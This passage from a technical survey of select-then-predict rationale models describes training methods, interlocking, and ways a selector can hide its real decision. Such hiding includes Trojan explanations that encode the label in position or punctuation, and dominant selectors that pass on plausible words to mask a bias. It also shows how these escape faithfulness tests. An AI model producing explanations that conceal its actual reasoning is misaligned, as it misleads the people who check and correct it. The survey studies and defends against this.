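where A and B are the two sums and τ is a constant called the temperature. Take q = 0.7 and suppose the noise happens to be 0.2 for keeping and 0.5 for dropping. Then A is −0.16 and B is −0.70. At τ = 1 the mask value is 0.63, and at τ = 0.1 it is 0.996. Both values change smoothly with q, so ordinary gradients can flow back to s. Bao and colleagues, in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018), trained a model of the Lei type this way, and Liu and colleagues describe it as the usual practice.

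The drawback is that a mask value such as 0.63 only partly hides a word. At high temperatures, p trains on texts with many such words. The gradients are steady, but *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) notes that they are unbiased for the smoothed objective and biased for the original one. At low temperatures, the masks are nearly binary, but the gradients become noisy again. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

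A "straight-through" version rounds the mask to zeros and ones before passing it to p, but computes the gradient as if the mask had not been rounded. This keeps the dropped words out of p's input during training, although the gradient is still an approximation. Choosing the temperature still means trading bias against noise, according to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026).

#### Stretched continuous variables

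Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted smooth gradients together with mask values that are often exactly 0 or 1. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. The selector outputs a and b for each word. To get a mask value, the model draws a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and computes:

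k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

mask value = min(1, max(0, t))

The second line stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.05 gives t = −0.09, so the mask value is exactly 0. A draw of 0.5 gives 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives t = 1.08, which becomes exactly 1. For these values of a and b, about 16% of draws end at 0 and 21% at 1. All the randomness comes from u, so the mask value is an ordinary function of a and b, and gradients can pass through it. The result is called HardKuma.

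The probability of a zero also has a simple formula, so the expected length of the rationale can be computed exactly, and the penalty no longer depends on which mask the model draws. Bastings and colleagues use this to set a target length, such as 10% of the text, and let training adjust the weight of the length penalty until the model meets it. When they tried the same with the REINFORCE model, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word. When both designs selected 7% of the text for ratings of how a beer feels in the mouth, 89.8% of the words HardKuma selected came from the right sentences, compared with 80.5% for the researchers' reimplementation of the earlier design.

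However, mask values can still be fractional after training. For each word, the finished model determines whether 0, 1 or a fraction is most likely. If a fraction is most likely, it uses an average value. A word with a mask value of 0.4 reaches p as a scaled-down vector, which may still be enough to identify the word. The guarantee still holds for words with a mask value of 0, but a highlighted word may have reached p either at full strength or scaled down.

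HardKuma also did poorly when Jain and colleagues rebuilt it on BERT. In sorting news stories by topic, its F1 ranged from 0.18 to 0.78 across starting points when it selected contiguous passages. They suspect that setting word vectors to zero disturbs models like BERT, especially when most of the layers are frozen, as they were in these experiments. They also used HardKuma's original settings without searching for better ones, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform.

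#### Avoiding the random draw altogether

Guerreiro and Martins regard both REINFORCE and the smoothed alternatives as brittle. In their system, SPECTRA, the selector gives each word a score, and an optimisation step turns the scores into a mask without any sampling. In the simplest case it finds the mask values zᵢ between 0 and 1 that maximise

s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ + … − ½(z₁² + z₂² + …)

where sᵢ is the score of the i-th word. Scores of 1.4, 0.6 and −0.3 then give mask values of 1, 0.6 and 0. Further terms reward keeping neighbouring words together, and a budget caps the total. The gradients are exact, and repeated runs vary less.

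Here, too, the mask can contain fractions, so limiting the sum of its values does not quite limit the number of words that p receives. For example, with a budget of one word, the three scores above give mask values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and p receives two words.

### Interlocking

Even with perfect gradients, training can settle on bad rationales because each network learns from the other. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) calls this problem *interlocking*.

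Suppose s has to choose one of the two sentences in the festival review. "Saw it at the festival" says little about the film, and the sentence about the acting says much more. Early in training, s happens to prefer the festival sentence, so p learns to make what it can of sentences like that. Here are the losses for each combination, using numbers from an example by Yu and colleagues:

| | p has adapted to acting sentences | p has adapted to festival sentences |
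|---|---|---|
| s selects the acting sentence | 1 | 10 |
| s selects the festival sentence | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1, but a model in the bottom right corner has a loss of 2 and is hard to improve. Changing only s raises the loss to 10, because p hasn't been trained on sentences about acting, and changing only p raises it to 20. With this predictor, the selector therefore gets a lower loss by continuing to choose the worse sentence.

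Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. Let q be the probability that s selects the acting sentence. The expected loss is q + 20(1 − q) with the first predictor and 10q + 2(1 − q) with the second. If training always switches to the better of the two, the loss starts at 2 when q = 0, rises to 7.3 at q = 2/3, then falls to 1 at q = 1. Gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces the loss, so it stays at q = 0.

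Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this. With any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities. When p always adapts fully to s, the loss is the lowest of many such lines, which makes it *concave*: between any two points it never dips below the straight line that joins them. A concave function can have a low point at each end with a hump in between, but it can also slope steadily downhill, as it would with a predictor whose loss is 1 on acting sentences and 2 on festival sentences. The trap arises because p gets so little training on sentences that s rarely selects.

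Predictors can adapt to very poor rationales. In an experiment on beer reviews, Liu and colleagues trained a selector with only the length and fragmentation penalties, so it picked about 10% of each text without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts scored only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests they contained little real evidence. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, but during training it would have given the selector a misleadingly good signal. The selector and predictor can even converge on meaningless patterns, such as the presence of a full stop.

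### How A2R responds

The solution that Yu and colleagues propose is called A2R, for "attention to rationale". It adds a second predictor that sees the whole text, with each word weighted by attention. The selector outputs one set of weights, which serves two purposes. The words with the highest weights form the rationale for the ordinary predictor p, and all the weights go to the second, attention-based predictor. Training then minimises two objectives:

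for p: loss of p + λ × disagreement

for s and the attention-based predictor: loss of the attention-based predictor + λ × disagreement

"Disagreement" measures how far apart the two predictors' output probabilities are, and λ sets its weight. The selector no longer learns directly from the loss of p. Because the attention-based predictor is trained at least a little on every sentence, it can respond when s puts slightly more weight on the better sentence. The disagreement term keeps the weights useful for p, which sees only the rationale. The attention-based predictor is discarded after training, leaving an ordinary select-then-predict model.

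Yu and colleagues tested A2R by provoking interlocking on purpose. They first trained p on nothing but the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about the beer's appearance, and then trained the whole model to predict the rating for aroma or for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). These are the results for aroma:

| Epochs of training on the first sentence | Original design: F1 against human marks | Original design: first sentence selected | A2R: F1 against human marks | A2R: first sentence selected |
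|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.5 | 14.5% | 69.2 | 10.4% |
| 15 | 49.3 | 31.2% | 51.7 | 35.7% |
| 20 | 11.0 | 80.5% | 46.3 | 41.5% |

A2R usually recovers from a bad start much better than the original design, but for palate, 20 epochs of bad training left both with an F1 of 0.6. A version in which s learned only from the attention-based predictor also failed, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the failure occurred instead because p had become so confident that its gradients nearly vanished.

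In that last test, the original design got 75.6% of the labels right, compared with 83.8% after normal training, even though its rationales almost never overlapped with the human annotations. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen a mediocre model and might not have guessed that it was basing its predictions on the wrong sentence.

Without any sabotage, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but made almost no difference for appearance. This fits the diagnosis, because in the early epochs of training for aroma or palate, the original design chose sentences about the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews, and it did not do this to a comparable extent for appearance.

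The theoretical case for A2R rests on assumptions about how the attention-based loss behaves, and *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) points out that A2R can't guarantee that interlocking won't occur. A2R also adds a parameter to tune, λ, although values between 0.1 and 2 all worked reasonably well. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) argue that earlier remedies only reduce the problem. They train the selector and the predictor separately, using a genetic search that generates many candidate solutions and builds on the best ones.

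### FRESH: one part after the other

The FRESH system of Jain and colleagues also separates the two parts, but more simply. A *support model* trained on full texts scores the words, the scores determine the mask, and a new predictor trains only on the resulting snippets.

For the support model, Jain and colleagues used BERT and took the scores either from gradients or from attention, though any post hoc method would do, including LIME. To turn the scores into a mask, they tried keeping the highest-scoring words wherever they stood, and keeping the unbroken passage with the highest total score. Suppose the support model gives these scores to the ten-word text:

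| The | first | hour | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb | throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

If the limit is three words, the first rule keeps "drags", "acting" and "superb". The second keeps "acting is superb", whose scores add up to 0.52. The length is a fixed setting, so FRESH needs no penalty terms. For datasets with human-marked rationales, Jain and colleagues set the length to the average of those rationales, which was 30% of the text for film reviews.

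None of these steps requires passing a gradient through a mask. Interlocking can't occur either, because the snippets are final before the new predictor starts to learn. Results varied less between runs, and on average the predictors were more accurate than those of the jointly trained designs on most of the datasets. However, training the new predictor can't correct the snippets, so any decisive words that the scores miss remain excluded.

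FRESH can use attention weights despite doubts about their faithfulness, because its rationales have to be faithful only to the new predictor, not to the support model.

For this to hold, the new predictor must take the snippet's words as input. The vectors that the support model computed for "acting is superb" could also carry information from "festival", which is outside the snippet. FRESH avoids this by training the predictor on a new dataset that contains only the snippets and their labels.

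Even random scores would leave this guarantee intact, although the snippets would then be poor evidence and the predictor would make more mistakes.

The support model still reads the whole text, so "festival" may have affected which words received high scores. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH doesn't readily show why it selected a particular snippet, or how the new predictor gets from the snippet to a label.

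## What the guarantee covers and what the selector can hide

A select-then-predict model guarantees that unselected words don't enter the predictor p, provided the mask contains only zeros and ones. More exactly, if two texts x and x′ satisfy

s(x) ⊙ x = s(x′) ⊙ x′

then the model gives them the same label, however much they differ elsewhere.

But the selector s reads every word, so an unselected word can change the label by changing the selection. Suppose s keeps "acting is superb" from the festival review and p outputs "positive", but when "festival" is replaced with "multiplex", s keeps "first hour drags" instead and p outputs "negative". (All outputs for the festival review in this section are invented.) Each rationale correctly shows what p received, but neither contains the word that changed the label.

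This gap affects what people can do with a rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine someone disputing a decision on the grounds that the model ignored an unselected word, and a developer checking whether the model used the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. In the example above, the objection would be mistaken, because the model did use "festival". The developer would probably inspect p, although the problem is in s.

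### Trojan explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a *Trojan explanation* if it carries information about the label in a way that its reader does not expect. In a simple example from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu and colleagues, 2019), the selector works out the label from the full text, then keeps only the first word if the label is negative and only the last word if it is positive. The predictor can get every label right by checking the word's position, which is visible because the dropped words leave gaps in the masked text.

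For the festival review, this selector would keep "superb", which looks like a good reason. For a positive review that ends "now out on DVD", it would keep "DVD". Both rationales are short and sufficient for the prediction. They are also faithful in the usual sense, since they contain every word that p received, but the words themselves play no part in the prediction.

A selector could also encode the label in ways other than position. It could keep commas for one label and full stops for another, or vary the number of capital letters. It could also signal one label by keeping no evidence for any of the others. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a similar case in a model of the type that Lei and colleagues introduced. The model correctly predicted a negative aroma label for a beer review with the complaint "stale cereal grains dominate", but its rationale was a single hyphen.

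Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether trained models leave such signals in their masks by training a separate recurrent network to guess a model's decision from the mask's zeros and ones alone. The table shows the percentage of decisions it guessed correctly. A dash marks a model they could not train successfully.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues' design | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
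| AG News (four news topics) | 25 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.22 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50 | 69.11 | – | 54.23 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.33 | 33.45 | – | 38.88 |

The masks usually contain some information about the decision, although for Lei and colleagues' design on medical trials there is practically none. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the result does not prove that p uses this signal, only that nothing guarantees it doesn't. The correlation could also have an innocent cause. If enthusiastic reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end, a selector that only finds the verdict will produce different masks for positive and negative reviews. For FRESH, the signal may not reach p, since a snippet passed on without gaps does not indicate its position in the text.

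In a second test, they tried to predict the decision from the rationale's length and its counts of capital letters and characters such as commas and dashes. On AG News, predictions from these features were correct 46.83% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 43.29% for FRESH, compared with 41.39% when the features came from the full text. On IMDB, the figures were 57.83%, 52.46% and 51.22%, in the same order. Selection therefore made these superficial features more informative, though the increase was small for FRESH.

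Better tests of this kind would not settle whether a rationale is a Trojan, because that depends on what its reader expects and the number of possible codes is unlimited. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the standard definition of faithfulness does not rule out Trojans.

### The dominant selector

A rationale can also mislead when p really does use the meaning of the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a *dominant selector*, which has in effect already decided the label and picks words that make the predictor agree. Their example is this invented film review:

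> Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short.

Suppose the selector learns to imitate human-marked rationales, and "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data. Annotators would avoid marking "Iran" as a reason to call a film bad. The selector therefore uses "Iran" to arrive at "negative" but passes "disappointed" to p, which outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. The rationale makes the model's prejudice look like an innocent mistake about the word "disappointed".

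The selector's hidden decision can turn a weak clue into a strong one that p can rely on, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose "disappointed" occurs in 100 negative reviews and 80 positive ones, because people also write "not disappointed". The word alone then makes "negative" only 100/180 = 56% likely. But suppose s passes the word to p only when the rest of the review points to "negative", which happens in 90 of those negative reviews and 8 of the positive ones. Then 90 of the 98 reviews in which p receives "disappointed" are negative, or 92%.

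In another example, two imaginary models give the same positive verdict on a long, mixed review of a book holder. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights enough of the review to serve as a summary. A user who wants to know whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision can't tell from the word "nice", because the first selector must have processed the review before picking a word that supports its verdict. The second rationale appears more useful, but only if its selector was in fact summarising. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a select-then-predict model can't guarantee this if its selector has access to the classification task during training, and they knew of no model whose selector lacked that access. They propose making the prediction first, from the full text, and then looking for supporting words.

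### A black box that passes on one word or two

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, turn the idea of a hidden decision into an explicit construction:

1. Train an ordinary black-box classifier, c′, on full texts.
2. Build a selector, s′, that keeps the first word if c′ predicts "positive" and the first two words if it predicts "negative".
3. Train a predictor, c, to reproduce the label of c′ from the selected words.

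For the festival review, the rationale is "Saw" if c′ predicts "positive" and "Saw it" if c′ predicts "negative". The predictor c only has to count words, so the new model is as accurate as c′. It is also no easier to understand than c′, although it has the required architecture and its rationales have at most two words.

Anyone who looked at a few of these rationales would notice something was wrong, so Zheng and colleagues describe a version in which s′ keeps the three most positive words if c′ predicts "positive", and the three most negative words otherwise. These rationales look sensible, but c′ still makes the decision in the same hidden way. A single neural network trained to imitate c′ and s′ together would look like an ordinary selector.

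They compare a rationale to the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. That list is also a condensed version of the input, and the final prediction depends only on it, yet few people would call it an explanation, because a black-box network produces it. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a person can read "acting is superb" and check whether it supports the label. But the reader learns only whether the words are good evidence, and in the disguised version they always would be.

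Zheng and colleagues disagree with Jacovi and Goldberg about the remedy. They want the selector to collect all the relevant evidence without bias before prediction, and they think the selector must be interpretable for anyone to verify that it does this.

#### Harmless changes to a sentence

The construction proves that such a model is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one. To study selectors trained in the ordinary way, Zheng and colleagues trained a HardKuma-style model and a REINFORCE model to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. The HardKuma-style model reached 47.3% accuracy and the REINFORCE model 43.3%, and each kept a little under a quarter of the words.

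They then replaced single nouns, verbs or adjectives with near-synonyms, such as "author" for "writer". A language model proposed the replacements and a synonym dictionary filtered them. Human raters judged that 91 of 100 sampled changes left the sentiment the same, and that the same rationale would still support the prediction in all 91. The analysis included only changes that did not alter the model's predicted label.

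| | HardKuma-style model | REINFORCE model |
|---|---|---|
| Word changes that altered the rationale | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Share of altered selections at the replaced word itself | 29.6% | 78.3% |

In the REINFORCE model, most alterations added or dropped the replaced word. In the HardKuma-style model, more than 70% affected other words, often five or more positions away. The alterations were spread over many sentences and showed no clear pattern.

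The researchers also tested whether people could learn to predict the selectors. Graduate students with a background in machine learning looked at ten real decisions, then saw pairs of sentences before and after a word change and had to match each sentence with its rationale. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that these selectors are hard to understand, but it only weakly supports the claim that they hide decisions. A sentence often contains several sets of words that support the same label, and a selector might switch between them for trivial reasons. Zheng and colleagues also counted a word in the HardKuma-style model as selected if its mask value was above zero, so some of the alterations may reflect tiny changes in value. The matching task was also difficult because the two sentences in each pair differed by only one word.

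### Why training can reward a code

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that joint training can favour codes. They consider methods that train s and p together and penalise the number of selected features, where a feature can be a word, a pixel or a medical measurement. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the optimal solution selects at most one feature per input.

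The proof assigns each label its own position. With two labels, the selector s could keep the first word of every positive review and nothing from a negative one, and the predictor p would make no mistakes. Under Lei and colleagues' penalties for words and switches, keeping "acting is superb" at the end of the festival review adds 0.0015 to the training loss, and keeping only "Saw" adds 0.0009. If both lead p to the right label, training favors "Saw".

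If the input leaves the label uncertain, the code can also represent that uncertainty. Each of the festival review's 16,384 possible masks could stand for a different probability of "positive".

In an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, a method called L2X identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time from a single pixel. One pixel's value can't distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from the position of the pixel the selector chose.

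Jethani and colleagues prove a second result about features that determine which other features matter. In their example, a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, is abnormal, the best evidence is an image of the heart. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the appropriate image. The predictor then infers from the type of image which rule to apply. Omitting the troponin value shortens the rationale without reducing accuracy, so the best solution under the training objective always omits it, even though it affects every prediction.

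Both results describe the optimum, which training may not reach. On artificial data with a feature of this kind, the jointly trained methods selected the feature in 24% to 62% of cases, partly because they had not reached the optimum. Text models trained with REINFORCE are presumably even further from it, which makes their codes less efficient, but it would be unwise to rely on bad training as a safeguard.

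### Testing what was left out

One remedy is to check the unselected words. Yu and colleagues add a *complement predictor*, which tries to predict the label from everything outside the rationale. The selector has to help the ordinary predictor and hinder this one. It pays a penalty of

max(0, loss of p − loss of the complement predictor + h)

which disappears only when the complement predictor's loss exceeds that of p by at least the margin h. If s keeps only the first or last word as a code, nearly all the evidence stays outside the rationale. The complement predictor then does well and the selector pays the penalty.

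The researchers also built an "introspective" selector, which first predicts the label from the full text and then uses it to choose the words. They expected this to improve accuracy but also to make codes easier to learn, and tested it with and without the complement predictor. These are the accuracies, in percent, on passages about the appearance of a beer:

| Selector | Predictor | Complement predictor |
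|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same, trained against a complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Introspective, trained against a complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

When the introspective selector was trained without the complement predictor, the text it left out allowed predictions almost as accurate as those of a model trained on the full passage, which scored 87.1%. To measure this for the versions trained without a complement predictor, the researchers trained one afterwards. Including the complement predictor in training reduced the leftover evidence considerably, but it still scored 73.6%, well above the 51.3% it scored when the rationale was the whole passage and left nothing out.

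The penalty also discourages some dominant selectors. If "Iran" predicts negative reviews, leaving it out of the rationale helps the complement predictor, so the penalty pushes s to include it. This effect is weaker for a word that is a poor predictor of the label by itself and only determines which other words matter.

However, Zheng and colleagues point out that s can satisfy the penalty and still use a code by selecting all the important evidence and adding the first word or the first two words as a signal. The complement predictor is then left with nothing useful, while p predicts from the signal and ignores the evidence. The extra words also make the rationale look more reasonable. A complement predictor therefore blocks only codes that leave out important evidence.

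### Sharing an encoder

Liu and colleagues try to stop p from learning such signals. In their system, FR, the selector and the predictor use the same encoder to turn words into vectors and differ only in a small final layer. The encoder first processes the full text so that s can choose a mask, then processes the selected words separately for p. Because p doesn't receive the vectors computed from the full text, the guarantee about unselected words still holds.

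An encoder that has to find informative words in full texts should learn to treat a hyphen as uninformative, and p has to use that same encoder. Liu and colleagues prove that in a perfectly trained model, p gives the same output for every rationale containing only uninformative words, so it can't predict "negative" from a hyphen and "positive" from a comma. They acknowledge that their analysis mainly covers idealised models that fit the data perfectly.

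They also tested FR by planting a code. Before joint training, they taught the selector to keep or drop the first word of a beer review according to the rating for palate. They stopped once this signal matched the rating in a certain share of reviews. Then they trained the whole model as usual:

| Signal matched the rating in about | Original design: accuracy | Original design: F1 against human marks | FR: accuracy | FR: F1 against human marks |
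|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| 71% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

Without a planted code, the two designs had similar F1 scores, 65.5 and 67.0. The original design almost never recovered from the stronger signals, and its accuracy did not reveal the problem. FR kept most of its rationale quality, although its score also fell as the signal became stronger.

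Brinner and Zarrieß argue that the shared encoder addresses the dominant selector because both parts have to focus on similar features. This seems too generous. The theorem covers only rationales without any informative words, and "disappointed" is informative. An encoder that has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews could still help s pass on the more plausible word, "disappointed". FR also chose words with the right sentiment but the wrong subject. For a positive rating of a hotel's cleanliness, it selected remarks about the breakfast and the friendly staff.

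### Training the parts separately

In FRESH, the system of Jain and colleagues, s and p can't be trained jointly to use a code, because the selection is final before p starts to learn. But Zheng and colleagues' construction also trains its predictor after the selector is finished, and a predictor trained this way can still learn a regular signal in the snippets, whether or not anybody intended it as a code. FRESH is protected mainly by how it chooses words. It keeps a fixed number of words with high attention or gradient scores, which leaves little room for a code based on length, and the scores aren't trained to pass information to p.

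A subtler leak is possible if the scores measure support for the label that the first classifier predicted. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanations computed for a predicted label can omit evidence against it and make the label appear more likely than it is. Suppose the first classifier predicts "positive" because of "festival". FRESH then keeps "acting is superb", which supports that label, and drops "drags", which counts against it. The second classifier receives only this one-sided snippet and also predicts "positive". Separate training stops the two parts from adapting to each other, but the first classifier can still act as a dominant selector.

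### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' remedy, trains p on random parts of each input, with each feature having a 50% chance of being kept. The selector then learns to find small sets of features from which this p predicts the right label. Since the random masks don't depend on the label, p can't learn that keeping the first word means "positive". Given only "Saw", p should output a probability of "positive" close to the overall share of positive reviews.

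The same idea provides a test for other methods, EVAL-X. It trains an independent model on random masks and measures how accurately that model predicts the label from a method's rationales. ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, is unsuitable for this purpose because its retrained model can learn the code. These are the results for handwritten digits, in percent:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
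|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| Joint training, otherwise similar to REAL-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's single pixels are nearly useless to a model that has not learned the selector's code. REAL-X does much better, and it also selected the troponin-like features in the artificial data every time. Two radiologists ranked the methods by whether their selections were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, and they almost always put REAL-X first. But REAL-X's accuracy also drops by seven points under EVAL-X. Since REAL-X's predictor and EVAL-X were both trained on random masks, the selector may have learned to exploit peculiarities of the predictor it was trained with.

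Long texts pose another problem. A random mask keeps about 72 words of a typical 145-word beer review and almost never as few as 15, so the predictor is trained on hardly any inputs as short as the rationales it has to evaluate. In theory it learns the right probabilities for every subset of words, but Jethani and colleagues admit that this may be hard in practice.

Random masks also do nothing against codes made from informative words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows this with a classifier that labels film reviews correctly 92.5% of the time. A simple procedure picks the words in each review that are most typical of the predicted label in the training data, using no other information about the classifier. Accuracy under EVAL-X was 83.7% with ten words per review, close enough to pass the test, and 92.4% with 100. With one word it was 61.5%, which would have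 failed.

This is essentially Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector. It passes EVAL-X because the words are evidence for the label, but the test can't show why the classifier chose that label. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) prove that EVAL-X and ROAR can both fail to rank explanations that contain no code above those that do. They propose a different score, STRIPE-X, and use it to find codes in explanations that large language models produced for the sentiment of film reviews.

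#### What a selector without leaks would look like

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the problem more strictly. A selector leaks if the fact that it made a particular selection reveals anything about the label or the unselected features beyond what the selected features already reveal. In their smallest example, two independent features are each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum:

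| First feature | Second feature | What the selector passes on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Here p can always get the sum right, even though one term isn't enough to compute it. The label is 1 if p receives the second feature, whatever its value, 2 if it receives the first, and 0 if it receives nothing.

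Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leaks if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. So in the festival review, replacing "festival" must not change the probability of selecting exactly "acting is superb". An ordinary selector reads the whole text, so it is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

REAL-X doesn't meet it either. On an artificial problem with ten features, the researchers calculated the highest accuracy a leak-free selector could achieve for a given number of selected features. REAL-X and three other methods all exceeded this limit. The festival review suggests how this can happen even when p has learned no code. p correctly treats "acting is superb" as positive and "first hour drags" as negative, but s has access to the whole review and selects which of the two phrases p receives. Random masks stop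 p from giving words an arbitrary meaning, but s can still select the evidence that fits its decision.

The paper's own method, SUWR, reveals features step by step. At each step, the selector uses only the features already revealed to determine whether to stop and, if not, what to reveal next. It can never hide a feature again after revealing it. An unselected word therefore can't influence the selection.

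The drawback of this condition is that the selector s cannot use the text to make its first choice. Suppose a text has two independent words and s must select exactly one. The probability of selecting the first word may depend only on the first word, and the probability of selecting the second may depend only on the second. Since the two probabilities sum to one, both must be the same for every text.

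SUWR beat REAL-X on small images of digits and clothes, where a fixed starting point works well because the objects are always in roughly the same place. Film reviews have no such layout, but the selector would still have to start at the same position in every review, such as the third word. It could not look for "superb" without revealing the words it read along the way.

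## What the constraint costs in accuracy

Select-then-predict models usually make more mistakes than ordinary classifiers, even though their selectors can pass hidden signals to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with people, who can highlight the reasons for a decision without making worse decisions. A person can decide first and highlight afterwards, but the predictor has to decide from the highlighted words alone.

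### Where the loss comes from

Discarding words can discard information about the label. Anyone who has the full text can run the selector s and obtain the rationale, so the rationale can't tell them anything new. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) expresses this with entropy, H, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the label:

H(label | full text) ≤ H(label | rationale)

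When two labels are equally common, a classifier starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which is correct. If the full text makes one label 95% certain, 0.29 bits remain, compared with 0.47 bits if the rationale makes it only 90% certain. The rationale and the full text leave the same uncertainty when the rationale keeps everything relevant to the label.

The inequality describes an ideal predictor, but a real one learns from limited data and may do better with fewer words because it has fewer irrelevant patterns to pick up. Liu and colleagues mention studies that use selection to clean training data for this reason.

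A length limit lowers accuracy more when the evidence is spread more widely. Suppose a film review has nine clauses, each of which independently matches the overall verdict with a probability of 70%. The majority of all nine gives the right verdict 90% of the time. With three clauses picked at random, this falls to 78%, and with one clause to 70%. A dominant selector can avoid the loss by reading all nine clauses and giving the predictor three that agree with the majority. This makes it the most accurate selector here, with the predictor right 90% of the time again, but a reader sees three unanimous clauses from a review that may have been split five to four.

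Some labels depend on how parts of a text relate to each other. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and changing almost any word in either sentence can reverse the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the loss of accuracy to selectors that summarise imperfectly, and they doubt that a summary is relevant to this kind of task.

Finally, a good short rationale may exist without training ever finding it. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, trained select-then-predict models of three sizes to sort small photographs into ten classes. They cut each picture into 196 patches and varied the share that the selector could keep. These are the accuracies in percent:

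| Target share of patches | Largest model | Medium model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.5 | 70.3 | 63.4 |
| 15% | 96.4 | 88.9 | 79.7 |
| 25% | 96.1 | 93.3 | 87.9 |
| 45% | 96.7 | 96.6 | 93.5 |
| 75% | 98.0 | 97.7 | 96.0 |
| Whole picture | 98.4 | 98.1 | 96.8 |

Longer rationales generally improve accuracy. But with the same pictures and the same 15% limit, the largest model loses only 2.0 points of accuracy, while the smallest loses 17.1. The missing patches alone can't explain that difference, so the smaller models must be worse at choosing patches, using them, or both.

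### The FRESH comparison of 2020

The best-known measurements for text come from Jain and colleagues, who compared their system FRESH with Lei and colleagues' jointly trained design on five datasets. They built every model on BERT or a similar model, all far smaller than today's large language models. In one of the datasets, MultiRC, the model is given a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and has to label the answer true or false.

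The scores below are macro F1, which averages F1 across labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Brackets give the lowest and highest scores across random seeds. For each dataset, the table shows the better of two versions of the older design and the best of four versions of FRESH.

| Dataset (average length) | Share kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
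| SST, film-review sentences (17 words) | 20% | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| AG News (30 words) | 20% | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Evidence Inference, medical trials (349 words) | 10% | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| Movies, full reviews (728 words) | 30% | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) |
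| MultiRC (297 words) | 20% | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |

FRESH loses one point on Movies and nine on SST. Thirty percent of a full review is more than 200 words, easily enough to include a verdict, while 20% of an SST sentence is about three words.

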